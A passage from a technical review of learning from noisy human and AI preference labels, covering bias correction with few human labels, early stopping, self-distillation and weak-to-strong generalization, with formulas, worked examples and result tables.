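| Change to the example | Human labels needed to overtake AI labels |
|---|---|
| None | 5,700 |
| Length counts a quarter as much as quality, not half | 23,500 |
| 1,000 features instead of 100 | 57,500 |
| Flip rates of 27% and 8%, as estimated above | 1,800 |
| 11 AI labels for every human label | 6,800 |

The crossing point rises if the AI is less biased or the preference is more complicated, and falls if the human labelers are more careful. The price of AI labels has little influence. Using eleven AI labels for each human label, roughly the price ratio Lee and colleagues estimated, raises the crossing point only from 5,700 to 6,800 human labels, and an unlimited free supply would raise it only to 6,900. By then the learner has nearly reached the AI's 85% ceiling, so more AI labels would barely improve it.

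Galatolo and Beloucif's DPO experiments show a crossing of this kind, with training on a small set of human labels overtaking training on a much larger noisy set. AlpacaFarm's result is consistent with a dataset size beyond the crossing point, but it comes from only one size. Finding the crossing point for GPT-4 labels would require training on datasets of several sizes, including small ones where GPT-4 labels might produce better models than human labels.

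### Human labels are biased too

In the worked example, human labels eventually outperform AI labels because people make only random mistakes. AlpacaFarm also gives people a bias of zero, but because it defines the right answer as their own majority vote. Any preference that most crowdworkers share therefore counts as correct, even if it has little to do with quality.

The crowdworkers did share some preferences about style. They chose the longer response 62% of the time and the response with a list 69% of the time. For the pool of simulated labelers, the rates were 64% and 63%, respectively. The length-favoring AI in the example, with its 10% flip rate, would choose the longer response 62% of the time, as often as the crowdworkers did. This doesn't prove the crowdworkers overrated length, since a longer answer can be more useful.

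The policies' responses suggest that human labelers at least sometimes favored longer answers, even ones with factual errors. After 40 steps of PPO on human labels, the average response had grown from 278 to 683 characters. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model answered in one sentence that the German people did. The policy trained on human labels wrote a full paragraph of history that called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor, though he was Germany's chancellor. Dubois and colleagues write that they can't tell whether preference training improved the policies' knowledge or faithfulness to facts.

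The choice of crowdworkers also shaped the reference. The researchers kept 16 of 34 applicants, all of whom agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. During the project, they dropped one person whose labels agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may have been guessing, but dropping them meant that agreement with GPT-4 partly determined whose labels defined zero bias.

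If people and the AI favor length equally, there is no crossing point. Both learners approach the same 85% ceiling, and the one trained on AI labels approaches it faster. Human labels work better in large datasets only if they are less biased than AI labels about what the developer wants the model to learn.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer with many AI labels and a few human ones can train on both, but this keeps the AI's bias. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, using votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They trained reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, and on both together. Human labels alone clearly beat Gemini's labels alone, and the mixture did no better than the human labels.

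Another option is to measure the bias and subtract it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, have the AI label the human-labeled pairs as well. The difference between the two losses on those pairs estimates how far the AI labels distort training, and their version of DPO removes it:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labeled}} \ell(\text{AI label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labeled}} w\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]$$

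Here ℓ is the DPO loss on one pair, *N* is the number of AI-labeled pairs and *n* is the number of human-labeled pairs. When different models wrote the two sets of responses, the weight *w* is needed to give more influence to human-labeled pairs that resemble the AI-labeled ones. Xia and colleagues report that the method performed almost as well as training on clean labels for every pair in tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, though in some tests a model replaced the human labelers.

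The subtraction removes the bias on average, but it adds noise because the estimate of the bias uses only *n* human labels. Suppose *w* is 1 and the AI and human labels match on a share *A* of pairs, with the mismatches spread evenly. Early in training, before the learner favors either response, the corrected training signal has about 4(1 − *A*) times the variance of the signal from human labels alone, even with unlimited AI labels. The correction therefore reduces noise only if the AI and human labels agree on more than 75% of pairs. Gemini's labels matched the Arena votes on 68% of pairs, so the corrected signal would have about 28% more variance than the signal from human labels alone.

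Applying only part of the correction avoids this loss, but the gain is still limited. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every unbiased method in this family has a variance of at least *S*/*n*, where *S* is the part of the variation in one human label's training signal that the AI label can't predict. Under the same assumptions as before, 68% agreement leaves *S* at 87% of the full variation. An unlimited supply of AI labels would then help only as much as collecting about 15% more human labels. At 90% agreement, it would help as much as having nearly three times as many human labels.

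To do better, a method has to accept some bias. Frankel and colleagues give the human correction a weight *a* between 0 and 1. With plenty of AI labels, the expected squared error of the training signal is

$$(1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

where *B* is the size of the AI's bias. The first term is the bias that remains, and the second is the noise from relying on few human labels. The error is smallest when

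$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

This formula turns the crossing point into a gradual shift. If *B* is 0.1 and *S* is 1, the best weight is 0.09 with 10 human labels, 0.5 with 100 and 0.91 with 1,000. The best mixture has a lower expected error than either kind of label alone, so in theory a developer never has to switch from one to the other.

In practice *B* is unknown beforehand, so the method estimates it during training from the same scarce human labels, using only those in the current batch at each step. In one experiment, the method came close to using AI labels alone when the simulated labeler was accurate, and settled on a mixture when the labeler was biased. Frankel and colleagues also applied it to DPO with a 3-billion-parameter model and report better results than earlier unbiased methods.

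All these corrections adjust the AI labels as a group. Driss and colleagues instead give each training pair its own weight. They calculate how a small increase in a pair's weight would change the trained reward model's loss on a small trusted set, then raise the weights of pairs that reduce the loss and lower the others. With 3,000 trusted comparisons from Arena's expert-level prompts, training on the weighted mixture of human and Gemini labels worked better than training on human labels alone, weighted or unweighted. Weighting also brought the results from Gemini's labels alone much closer to those from human labels.

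The test set contained 547 pairs from the same expert-level data, so the result is best read as an improvement in predicting Arena voters. The weighted models also had 3,000 extra human labels. But in a separate experiment on science, math and coding, Driss and colleagues kept the number of trusted pairs fixed and varied how they used them. At every budget tested, reserving 250 of these pairs to set the weights and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them.

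They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that weighting examples individually can remove a bias that adding more data can't. In their example, half the labels are right and the other half contain a small error tied to an irrelevant feature. Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on the few trusted examples leaves some of the error in place, however large the dataset. Choosing the subset that best predicts the trusted examples removes the error in the limit. The proof assumes there are enough correctly labeled examples to choose from, including examples of every kind that matters. If an AI labeler is wrong on every pair of some kind, weighting can discard those labels but can't correct them.

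*CleanRM*, the method that Pan and colleagues tested with 5% clean labels, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong instead of how useful it is. For each response, a small network predicts the chance that noise turned a good rating into a bad one and the chance of the reverse. The method uses these estimates to correct the ratings, and adjusts the network until the corrected ratings resemble the clean ratings of similar responses. The reward model then trains with a loss corrected for the estimated error rates.

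*CleanRM* also improved policies. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, Qwen3 8B scored 0.665 for safety when trained against an uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with the best of the four other corrections tested, and 0.794 with *CleanRM*. But the method assumes that the two error rates for a response add up to less than 1, so that its noisy rating still correlates positively with the correct one. The simulated noise in Pan and colleagues' tests met this condition. A labeler that always prefers the longer of two responses, even when it is worse, would violate it.

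## Implicit regularization: why learners fit the pattern before the mistakes

Corrections such as *CleanRM* need some trusted labels. Ordinary training can suppress scattered mistakes without them, because networks tend to learn what many examples have in common before they learn the exceptions. If training stops before the network fits the wrong labels, it can still judge those pairs correctly.

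Regularization is anything that steers a learner toward some of the solutions that fit its data and away from others. Developers can add it explicitly, for instance by penalizing large weights. Implicit regularization comes from features of the training procedure itself, such as the starting point or the number of steps.

### Networks that can memorize random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 image set with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still fitted all the training labels, but it classified only 9.8% of new images correctly, no better than guessing among the ten categories. With the true labels and no explicit regularization, the same network classified 85.8% of new images correctly. A larger network reproduced 95.2% of a million random labels on ImageNet,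 which has 1,000 categories.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it was puzzling that neural networks predict well. They can fit random labels, so the classical explanation for good predictions, that a model can represent only fairly simple rules, doesn't apply to them. Explicit regularization doesn't explain their success either. On CIFAR-10, adding a weight penalty and randomly cropped images raised accuracy only from 85.8% to 89.1%, and most networks could still fit random labels with regularizers switched on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is part of the explanation. In linear models, it settles on a solution with small weights.

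In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and tracked accuracy on separate, correctly labeled images during training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, then fell as the network memorized the random ones. In another experiment, they trained 100 networks from different starting points for one pass through the data. The networks consistently got some images right and others wrong when the data was real. Images in random data differed much less in difficulty, as one would expect if there were few shared patterns to learn early.

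### Why shared patterns come first

A linear model shows how this happens. Let *y* be the training labels and *f* the learner's current scores for the same examples. With squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the scores by

$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \eta K (y - f_t)$$

where η is the step size and the matrix *K* records how similar any two examples look to the learner. *K* has a set of directions, each a pattern of scores across the whole dataset, and each direction has an eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalue is large when many examples share the features behind the pattern. Every step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − ηλ, so after *t* steps gradient descent has fitted this share of it:

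$$1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

With a step size of 0.1, the shares are:

| Steps | Direction with eigenvalue 1 | Direction with eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

If the true pattern lies in the direction with eigenvalue 1 and the noise is spread over all directions, a model stopped after 50 steps learns almost all of the pattern and leaves out most of the noise.

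In a hypothetical set of 100 preference pairs, all the pairs share one feature that points to the better response, with an eigenvalue of about 1. Each pair also has a unique detail with an eigenvalue of 0.01, and 25 of the labels are wrong. A score of +1 means that the learner fully favors the better response, and −1 that it fully favors the worse one. After 50 steps, the learner scores +0.52 on the correctly labeled pairs and +0.42 on the mislabeled ones, so it favors the better response in all 100. With more training, the unique details slowly pull the mislabeled pairs toward −1, and after about 405 steps the learner begins to reproduce the wrong labels. With 40 wrong labels, this happens after about 180 steps.

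The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* describes the same process in neural networks. Early in training, updates from mislabeled examples point in conflicting directions and largely cancel out, while updates from shared patterns add up.

Memorizing a wrong label harms predictions on new pairs only if those pairs share the details that the learner used to memorize it. In the example, new pairs never share those details, so memorization would be harmless. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In the experiments by Arpit and colleagues, however, memorization lowered accuracy on new images.

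### What early stopping guarantees

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that a neural network can learn the correct labels before it fits the wrong ones. The proof assumes that the network has one wide hidden layer, that the data form tight clusters, and that all examples in a cluster have the same correct label. For labels coded as −1 and +1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. With high probability, gradient descent then reaches a point at which the network gives the right label to every example, including the mislabeled ones. The number of steps this takes depends on how the clusters are arranged, not on the number of examples.

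They also proved that memorizing wrong labels requires the network's weights to move far from their initial values. To give different labels to two nearly identical inputs, the network has to amplify a tiny difference between them, and the closer the inputs, the further the weights must move. Penalizing the weights' distance from their initial values could therefore work much like early stopping.

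Real networks seem to have the few dominant directions this argument requires. Li and colleagues examined a network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 images of airplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 directions had a singular value above a tenth of the largest. The eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, so nearly all directions had eigenvalues less than a hundredth of the largest, much like the noise directions in the example.

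The proof requires the limit of a quarter, but early stopping can work beyond it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the researchers gave half of the 50,000 training images a random label. A network whose training was stopped early matched the true labels on nearly 100% of those images, while a network trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly. Early stopping tolerates fewer errors in preference labels, because the errors all fall on one wrong answer instead of being spread over several.

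Developers don't need clean labels to decide when to stop training if the noise is random. The formula for random noise implies that a learner's agreement with noisy held-out labels rises and falls with its accuracy, so both peak at the same point.

### Short training on preference labels

Preference training is usually brief, which may be one reason it tolerates noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues observed that their networks began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data. But those networks started from random weights, and a pretrained language model can pick up details faster. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its reward models tended to overfit after a single epoch.

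Im and Li assume short training in their theory of DPO and related methods. Their guarantee holds only while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value, so it doesn't apply to a policy that has memorized its labels. Their language-model experiments lasted two epochs.

The linear model may also explain why accuracy in these experiments held up under more noise when the language model already represented the two kinds of statement very differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between the two average representations was 18.3 for the behavior that was more robust to noise and 5.1 for the other. A wider separation gives the true pattern a larger eigenvalue, so training fits it sooner.

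In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), Duan, Rong and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models for two epochs, with and without flipping 25% of the labels at random. They used low-rank updates, which freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs. Its last column is an estimate based on the formula for random noise, which treats 400,000 pairs with 25% flips as equivalent to 100,000 pairs without them. The estimate assumes that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

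| Base model | 40,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs, 25% flipped | 400,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs, 25% flipped | Estimate for 400,000 pairs, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68.8% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.5% | 71.2% | 76.6% | 74.5% | 75.3% |

The measured accuracies are only 0.6 and 0.8 points below the estimates, so most of the damage seems to come from the unavoidable loss of information, and little from memorization. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would count how many of the flipped labels the reward model reproduces after each epoch.

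The experiment doesn't show whether low-rank updates helped, because Duan and colleagues didn't compare them with full training on the same noisy labels. A low-rank update to a model of this size still has millions of adjustable weights, in principle enough to memorize 40,000 labels, so it may slow memorization but can't reliably prevent it.

Regularization toward the starting model is also weaker than it looks. RLHF penalizes distance from the reference policy only during policy training, after the reward model has learned from its labels. DPO measures every change relative to the reference policy, but if each pair has one label, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, whatever the value of β. Only the limited number of training steps keeps the policy close to its starting point. IPO penalizes the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, so the loss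 stops favoring a wider gap once the target is reached. With enough training, an IPO policy could still favor the wrong response in every mislabeled pair, but only by a limited margin.

Explicit regularization may add little when training is already short. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slowed the memorization of random labels without much harm to learning from real ones. But in Gao and colleagues' DPO experiments, more dropout made policies worse, possibly because those policies hadn't memorized enough for dropout to help.

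Fine-tuned language models can still copy their labeler's mistakes. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on math solutions written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. The large model then solved 75.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school math test. When they kept only the training problems on which the small model's repeated attempts mostly agreed, the score rose to 80.3%. They attribute the lower score to overfitting on wrong answers. However, the large model may have learned patterns in the small model's mistakes instead of memorizing them. Worked solutions also contain far more to copy than preference labels do.

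### Relabeling as a second round of smoothing

A small model that learns from human labels and then labels pairs for another model can pass on only what it learned. If it learned the shared pattern and few of the mistakes, its labels may be cleaner than the ones it trained on. The simplest case is self-distillation, in which a new model trains on the predictions of an earlier model with the same architecture.

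Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out what each round does in a regression model with a penalty on complex solutions. A round multiplies the part of the labels in a direction with eigenvalue *d* by

$$\frac{d}{c+d}$$

where *c* reflects the strength of the penalty. In their analysis *c* changes from round to round, but a fixed value of 0.1 shows the effect:

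| Rounds of training | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.1 | Eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 38.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

If the direction with eigenvalue 0.01 contains only noise, the second round removes most of what is left of it and barely weakens the main pattern. But the direction with eigenvalue 0.1 might be a real preference that matters on only a few pairs, such as a taste for sympathy over practical advice, and a few rounds nearly erase it. When Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten rounds with image classifiers, accuracy on new images rose and then fell.

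A stronger penalty in a single round can't fully replace the extra rounds. However large *c* is, one round shrinks the 0.01 direction at most 100 times as much as the main pattern, whereas three rounds at *c* = 0.1 shrink it 1,000 times as much. But relabeling does nothing if the teacher has fitted its labels exactly and relabels the same examples, because the teacher then returns the labels it was trained on.

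In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) studied when the second round is worthwhile by training the student on a mixture of the teacher's predictions and the original labels. Giving more weight to the teacher reduces the error caused by label noise but increases bias, because the student also misses whatever the teacher failed to learn. The best weight on the teacher therefore rises with the noise. In their formula for a single direction, a second round helps only if the teacher's penalty was too weak for the amount of noise. With several directions, a second round can do better than any choice of penalty alone.

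Their experiments with image classifiers followed this pattern. Students that learned only from the teacher's predictions did no better than the teacher when the original labels were clean, but improved on it more as the researchers corrupted more labels. With 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, results on several datasets were best when the weight on the teacher's predictions was above 1, which moved the student away from the original labels.

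A labeler that records only its choices, without probabilities, can also remove noise. In the example with 100 pairs, the learner was right on every pair after 50 steps, so its choices would form an error-free dataset, even though 25 of the labels it was trained on were wrong. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that retraining a model on its own choices can make it more accurate when the original labels are noisy. In one illustration with two well-separated classes, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67%.

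Relabeling could explain why labels from Tao and Li's small model, OPT-125M, trained students about as well as human labels did. OPT-125M labeled pairs it hadn't trained on, so it couldn't repeat human mistakes it had memorized for those pairs. If about a quarter of the human labels were wrong, there was also plenty of noise to remove. But a model this small probably missed many finer preferences, and students couldn't learn those from its labels. We can't tell from the theory which effect was larger, because it covers only a teacher and student of the same kind.

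If smoothing explains the benefit, developers could get it without replacing people with AI. They could split the human labels in half, train a model on each half, and have each model relabel the half it hadn't seen. Comparing AI labels with these smoothed human labels would show whether the AI labeler adds anything beyond smoothing.

### Systematic errors are patterns too

Early stopping and relabeling remove mistakes that have little in common with each other. They are less effective against systematic errors, which share a pattern that gradient descent can learn almost as quickly as the true preference.

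Suppose 20 of the 100 labels in the earlier example are wrong. If the errors are scattered, the learner begins to reproduce them after about 470 steps. Now suppose the labeler is wrong on the 20 pairs where the worse response is much longer, and the learner can use length as easily as quality. The learner begins to prefer the worse response on those pairs after 28 steps.

Held-out labels from the same labeler would not reveal the problem. In this example, the learner's agreement with them would rise from 80% to 100% as it adopted the labeler's error, so a developer who used them to decide when to stop would keep training. The theorem by Li and colleagues doesn't apply here, because most of the labels in the cluster of long responses are wrong.

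The reward models trained by Duan and colleagues show how brief training can withstand random label flips and still leave a strong bias. They tested a Gemma 2B reward model, trained on 40,000 pairs without added noise, on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted. The model scored the better response higher only 33.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and its scores correlated with response length at 0.488. The training labels may have been correct, since longer responses may often have been better in that dataset, but the model relied on length or formatting even where they were misleading. A new type of reward model designed to ignore such features reduced the correlation to 0.123 but raised accuracy on these pairs by only 2.7 points.

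## Learners more capable than their labelers

Early stopping can help even a learner that is no more capable than its labeler, but a more capable learner has a further advantage. Suppose a small model labels pairs in which one response contains a false statement. It picks the accurate response only 65% of the time because it often can't identify the false statement, but a larger model may be able to. If the larger model learns from the labels to prefer accurate responses, it can apply that standard better than the small model did.

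Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable pretrained model, the student, trains on labels from a weaker model, the teacher, and ends up more accurate than the teacher. The student may still do worse than a model trained on human labels.

### How much of the gap students close

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the idea at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show the best it could be expected to do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

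$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one experiment, the teacher classified 56.6% of test images correctly, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

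| Task | PGR with ordinary training | PGR with added methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, for the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size relabeled the data in steps |
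| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40% |

Reward modeling, the task closest to learning from AI preference labels, had the poorest results. If a teacher is right on 65% of pairs and the ceiling model on 75%, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 10% means the student is only one point more accurate than its teacher. The correct labels in this task were human labels collected to train ChatGPT, so a model trained on AI labels would need a PGR above 100% to outperform one trained on those human labels.

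Burns and colleagues do not settle why reward modeling went so badly. The ceiling model may have had an unfair advantage, since it learned the human labelers' habits directly, while the student could learn only the habits that the teacher had picked up. Random errors in the human test labels can't be the reason, because they would pull all three accuracies toward 50% by the same factor and leave the PGR unchanged.

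Another possibility is that pretraining hadn't made the relevant qualities easy for the student to find. To test this, Burns and colleagues first trained the large models to predict the text of the responses, without any preference labels. This raised the PGR by 10–20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. But some of those responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the extra training could have added knowledge as well as making existing knowledge easier to use. The 30–40% in the table also depends on using correct labels to decide when to stop training.

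### Which mistakes students copy

On new examples, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some of the teachers' mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 examples out of 100. If the student gives the teacher's answer on 67 of those and on 22 of the other 30, it agrees with the teacher 89 times and is right 75 times. A student beats its teacher only if it changes more wrong answers than right ones, and here it changes 8 wrong answers and 3 right ones.

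Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. They still picked up some as training went on. In reward modeling, when the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

Burns and colleagues then changed the kind of mistake in the labels while keeping the number the same. They trained simple classifiers to answer science questions using a language model's internal features. The teachers used some of the features and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce its teacher exactly. These students were hardly more accurate than their teachers. When the teachers' mistakes were replaced with random flips, the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random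 flips to one teacher's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the original teacher, so it had averaged out the flips and kept the teacher's own mistakes.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuned language models. When all the wrong labels fell on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into each prompt, which made copying trivial, and the average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

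*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about how to choose between teachers that make different mistakes. Noise does not help by itself. When Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels from ordinary teachers, the students reproduced those labels less closely early in training but ended up no more accurate.

A student model's activations may also contain information about the correct answer that its outputs don't show. On a subset of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the large model's final activations reached 72% accuracy. After the model was fine-tuned on the teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations, which is one reason a small set of trusted labels can be worth adding afterwards.

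### Later results on preference data

Tao and Li's students, which learned from a labeler a tenth their size, nearly matched students trained on human labels. Most such experiments test the student on the same kind of data the labeler annotated. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, also tested students on other preference datasets.

Their teachers were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, trained as reward models on human or other reference labels for half of a dataset. Each teacher gave soft labels to the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter student from the same family then trained on those labels. The table shows some of the differences in accuracy between student and teacher, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

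| Student and training method | Trained on | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary training | Anthropic's harmlessness data | +1.48 | +0.52 on RAIL |
| Llama, student helps write the labeling principles | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | +9.95 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, +6.25 on UltraFeedback |
| Qwen, penalty for changing its internal features | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | −2.61 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, +4.69 on UltraFeedback |

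Le and colleagues' method, in the last row, keeps the student's features close to those it had before preference training. With UltraFeedback as the training data, it raised the gain on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. These results support the idea that much of a student's advantage comes from pretraining and that preference training can erode it. The −2.61 shows that protecting the features isn't always enough.

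PGR is a poor measure for data like this. One student in the study had a PGR of 1,537.5%, which can happen only if the ceiling model and the teacher were almost equally accurate. The same student did not improve on its teacher on a different dataset.

PGRs above 100% also appear in math. After filtering worked solutions, Shi and colleagues added a second step in which the improved student solved the discarded problems to produce more training data. Llama 3 70B's PGR on GSM8K rose from 7.19% without filtering to 120.50% with both steps. By these figures, the ceiling model solved about 80.4% of the test problems and the best student 81.5%. The difference is about 15 problems out of 1,319, so it could be chance.

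The second step mattered because strict filtering removes hard problems. On a math dataset with five difficulty levels, the strictest filter lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66. Developers who keep only an AI labeler's most confident preference labels may lose hard pairs in the same way.

### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. Let *g* be the true score of a response, *w* the teacher's score and *s* the student's score. Then

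$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-g)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(w-g)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof treats each scoring rule as a point, and the average squared difference between two rules as the squared distance between them. The rules the student can learn form a region that contains the true rule but usually not the teacher's. Training on the teacher's scores takes the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher's rule, called the teacher's projection. The numbers in the diagram are squared distances.

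```
 teacher
    |  \
    |     \    0.30
0.12|        \
    |           \
 student ------- truth
          0.18
```

The region must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This ensures that the angle at the student is at least 90°. If the angle were smaller, some point on the line from the student to the truth would be inside the region and closer to the teacher, so the student wouldn't be the nearest point. With a right angle, Pythagoras's theorem gives 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. With a wider angle, the student's error is even smaller.

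An example with preferences shows what the theorem requires. Suppose the true score of a response is its quality *q*, and the teacher's score is 0.58*q* + 0.35*l*, where *l* is length and *q* and *l* are independent standard normal variables. The teacher's error is 0.42² + 0.35², or about 0.30, and it ranks 83% of pairs correctly. A student that can represent quality but not length learns the score 0.58*q*. Its disagreement with the teacher is 0.12 and its error is 0.18. It ranks every pair correctly because shrinking all the scores doesn't change their order.

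If the student can also represent length, the nearest point to the teacher is the teacher itself. Their disagreement is then zero, the error stays at 0.30, and the student gets the same 17% of pairs wrong. A language model can easily represent length, so the theorem predicts no correction of a length bias, however capable the student is in other ways.

Other conditions fit preference training only loosely. The theorem uses squared error, but developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, which treats preference learning as classification, and Charikar and colleagues don't cover classification. The convexity condition holds if training changes only the model's last layer, but developers usually adjust many layers. The basic theorem also assumes unlimited labels and a student that can represent the truth exactly. A second version relaxes these two conditions but adds error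 terms.

The relationship held approximately in experiments that predicted properties of molecules. On one dataset, eight teachers of different sizes each trained a student. All eight students had larger errors than the simple bound allows, so its conditions didn't hold exactly. But the student with the lowest bound, 0.897, also had the lowest error, 1.071. Developers can calculate disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but disagreement alone isn't evidence of improvement, because a poor student also disagrees with its teacher.

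### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

If a student can't separate the teacher's mistakes from similar, correctly labeled examples, it may be unable to learn the mistakes without getting those examples wrong too. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses this idea to prove a guarantee for classification. The theory covers teachers that always give the same answer to the same example, as many AI labelers do.

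Take all the examples that share a right answer, and let α be the proportion the teacher gets wrong. Call the correctly labeled examples *B* and the mislabeled ones *A*. Two examples are neighbors if they are similar, for instance if one is a paraphrase of the other, and *N*(*U*) is the set of all neighbors of examples in *U*. The expansion condition is

$$P\big(N(U)\mid A\big) > c\,P\big(U\mid B\big)$$

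The condition must hold for every sufficiently large set *U* of correctly labeled examples that the student might get right while treating their neighbors alike. It requires the fraction of mislabeled examples with a neighbor in *U* to be more than *c* times the fraction of correctly labeled examples in *U*. If *c* is 0.8 and *U* contains 90% of the correctly labeled examples, then more than 72% of the mislabeled ones have a neighbor in *U*. A student that is right on *U* and gives neighbors the same answer will also be right on these mislabeled examples, even though the teacher's labels for them are wrong.

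Let *D* be how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and ρ how often it gives an example and one of its neighbors different answers. If *D* and ρ are small enough, the student's true error is at most

$$D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

Without the expansion condition, the best general guarantee is that the student's error is at most *D* + α, which is never lower than the teacher's error. Expansion lowers the bound, and the middle term becomes negative once *c* is above two thirds. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples, the student disagrees with it on 20%, *c* is 1 and ρ is 0, then the student's error is at most 10%, half the teacher's.

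Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with a very crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used features from a pretrained language model. The student's errors are the worst of five runs, measured on reviews the teacher had labeled.

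| Reviews | Teacher's error | Expansion *c* | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive reviews, where expansion was weaker. A student that only counted words could do no better than the teacher on either kind of review, because it could put all its weight on the same two words as the teacher and copy every label.

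A length-biased labeler violates the conditions in preference data. Suppose the labeler is wrong whenever the worse response is much longer. If neighbors are paraphrases of similar length, the neighbors of a mislabeled pair are also mislabeled, so *c* is zero. If neighbors also include shortened versions, many mislabeled pairs have correctly labeled neighbors. But the conditions then require the student to give the same answer regardless of length, which it won't do if it has learned the bias.

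### Learning from nearly random labels

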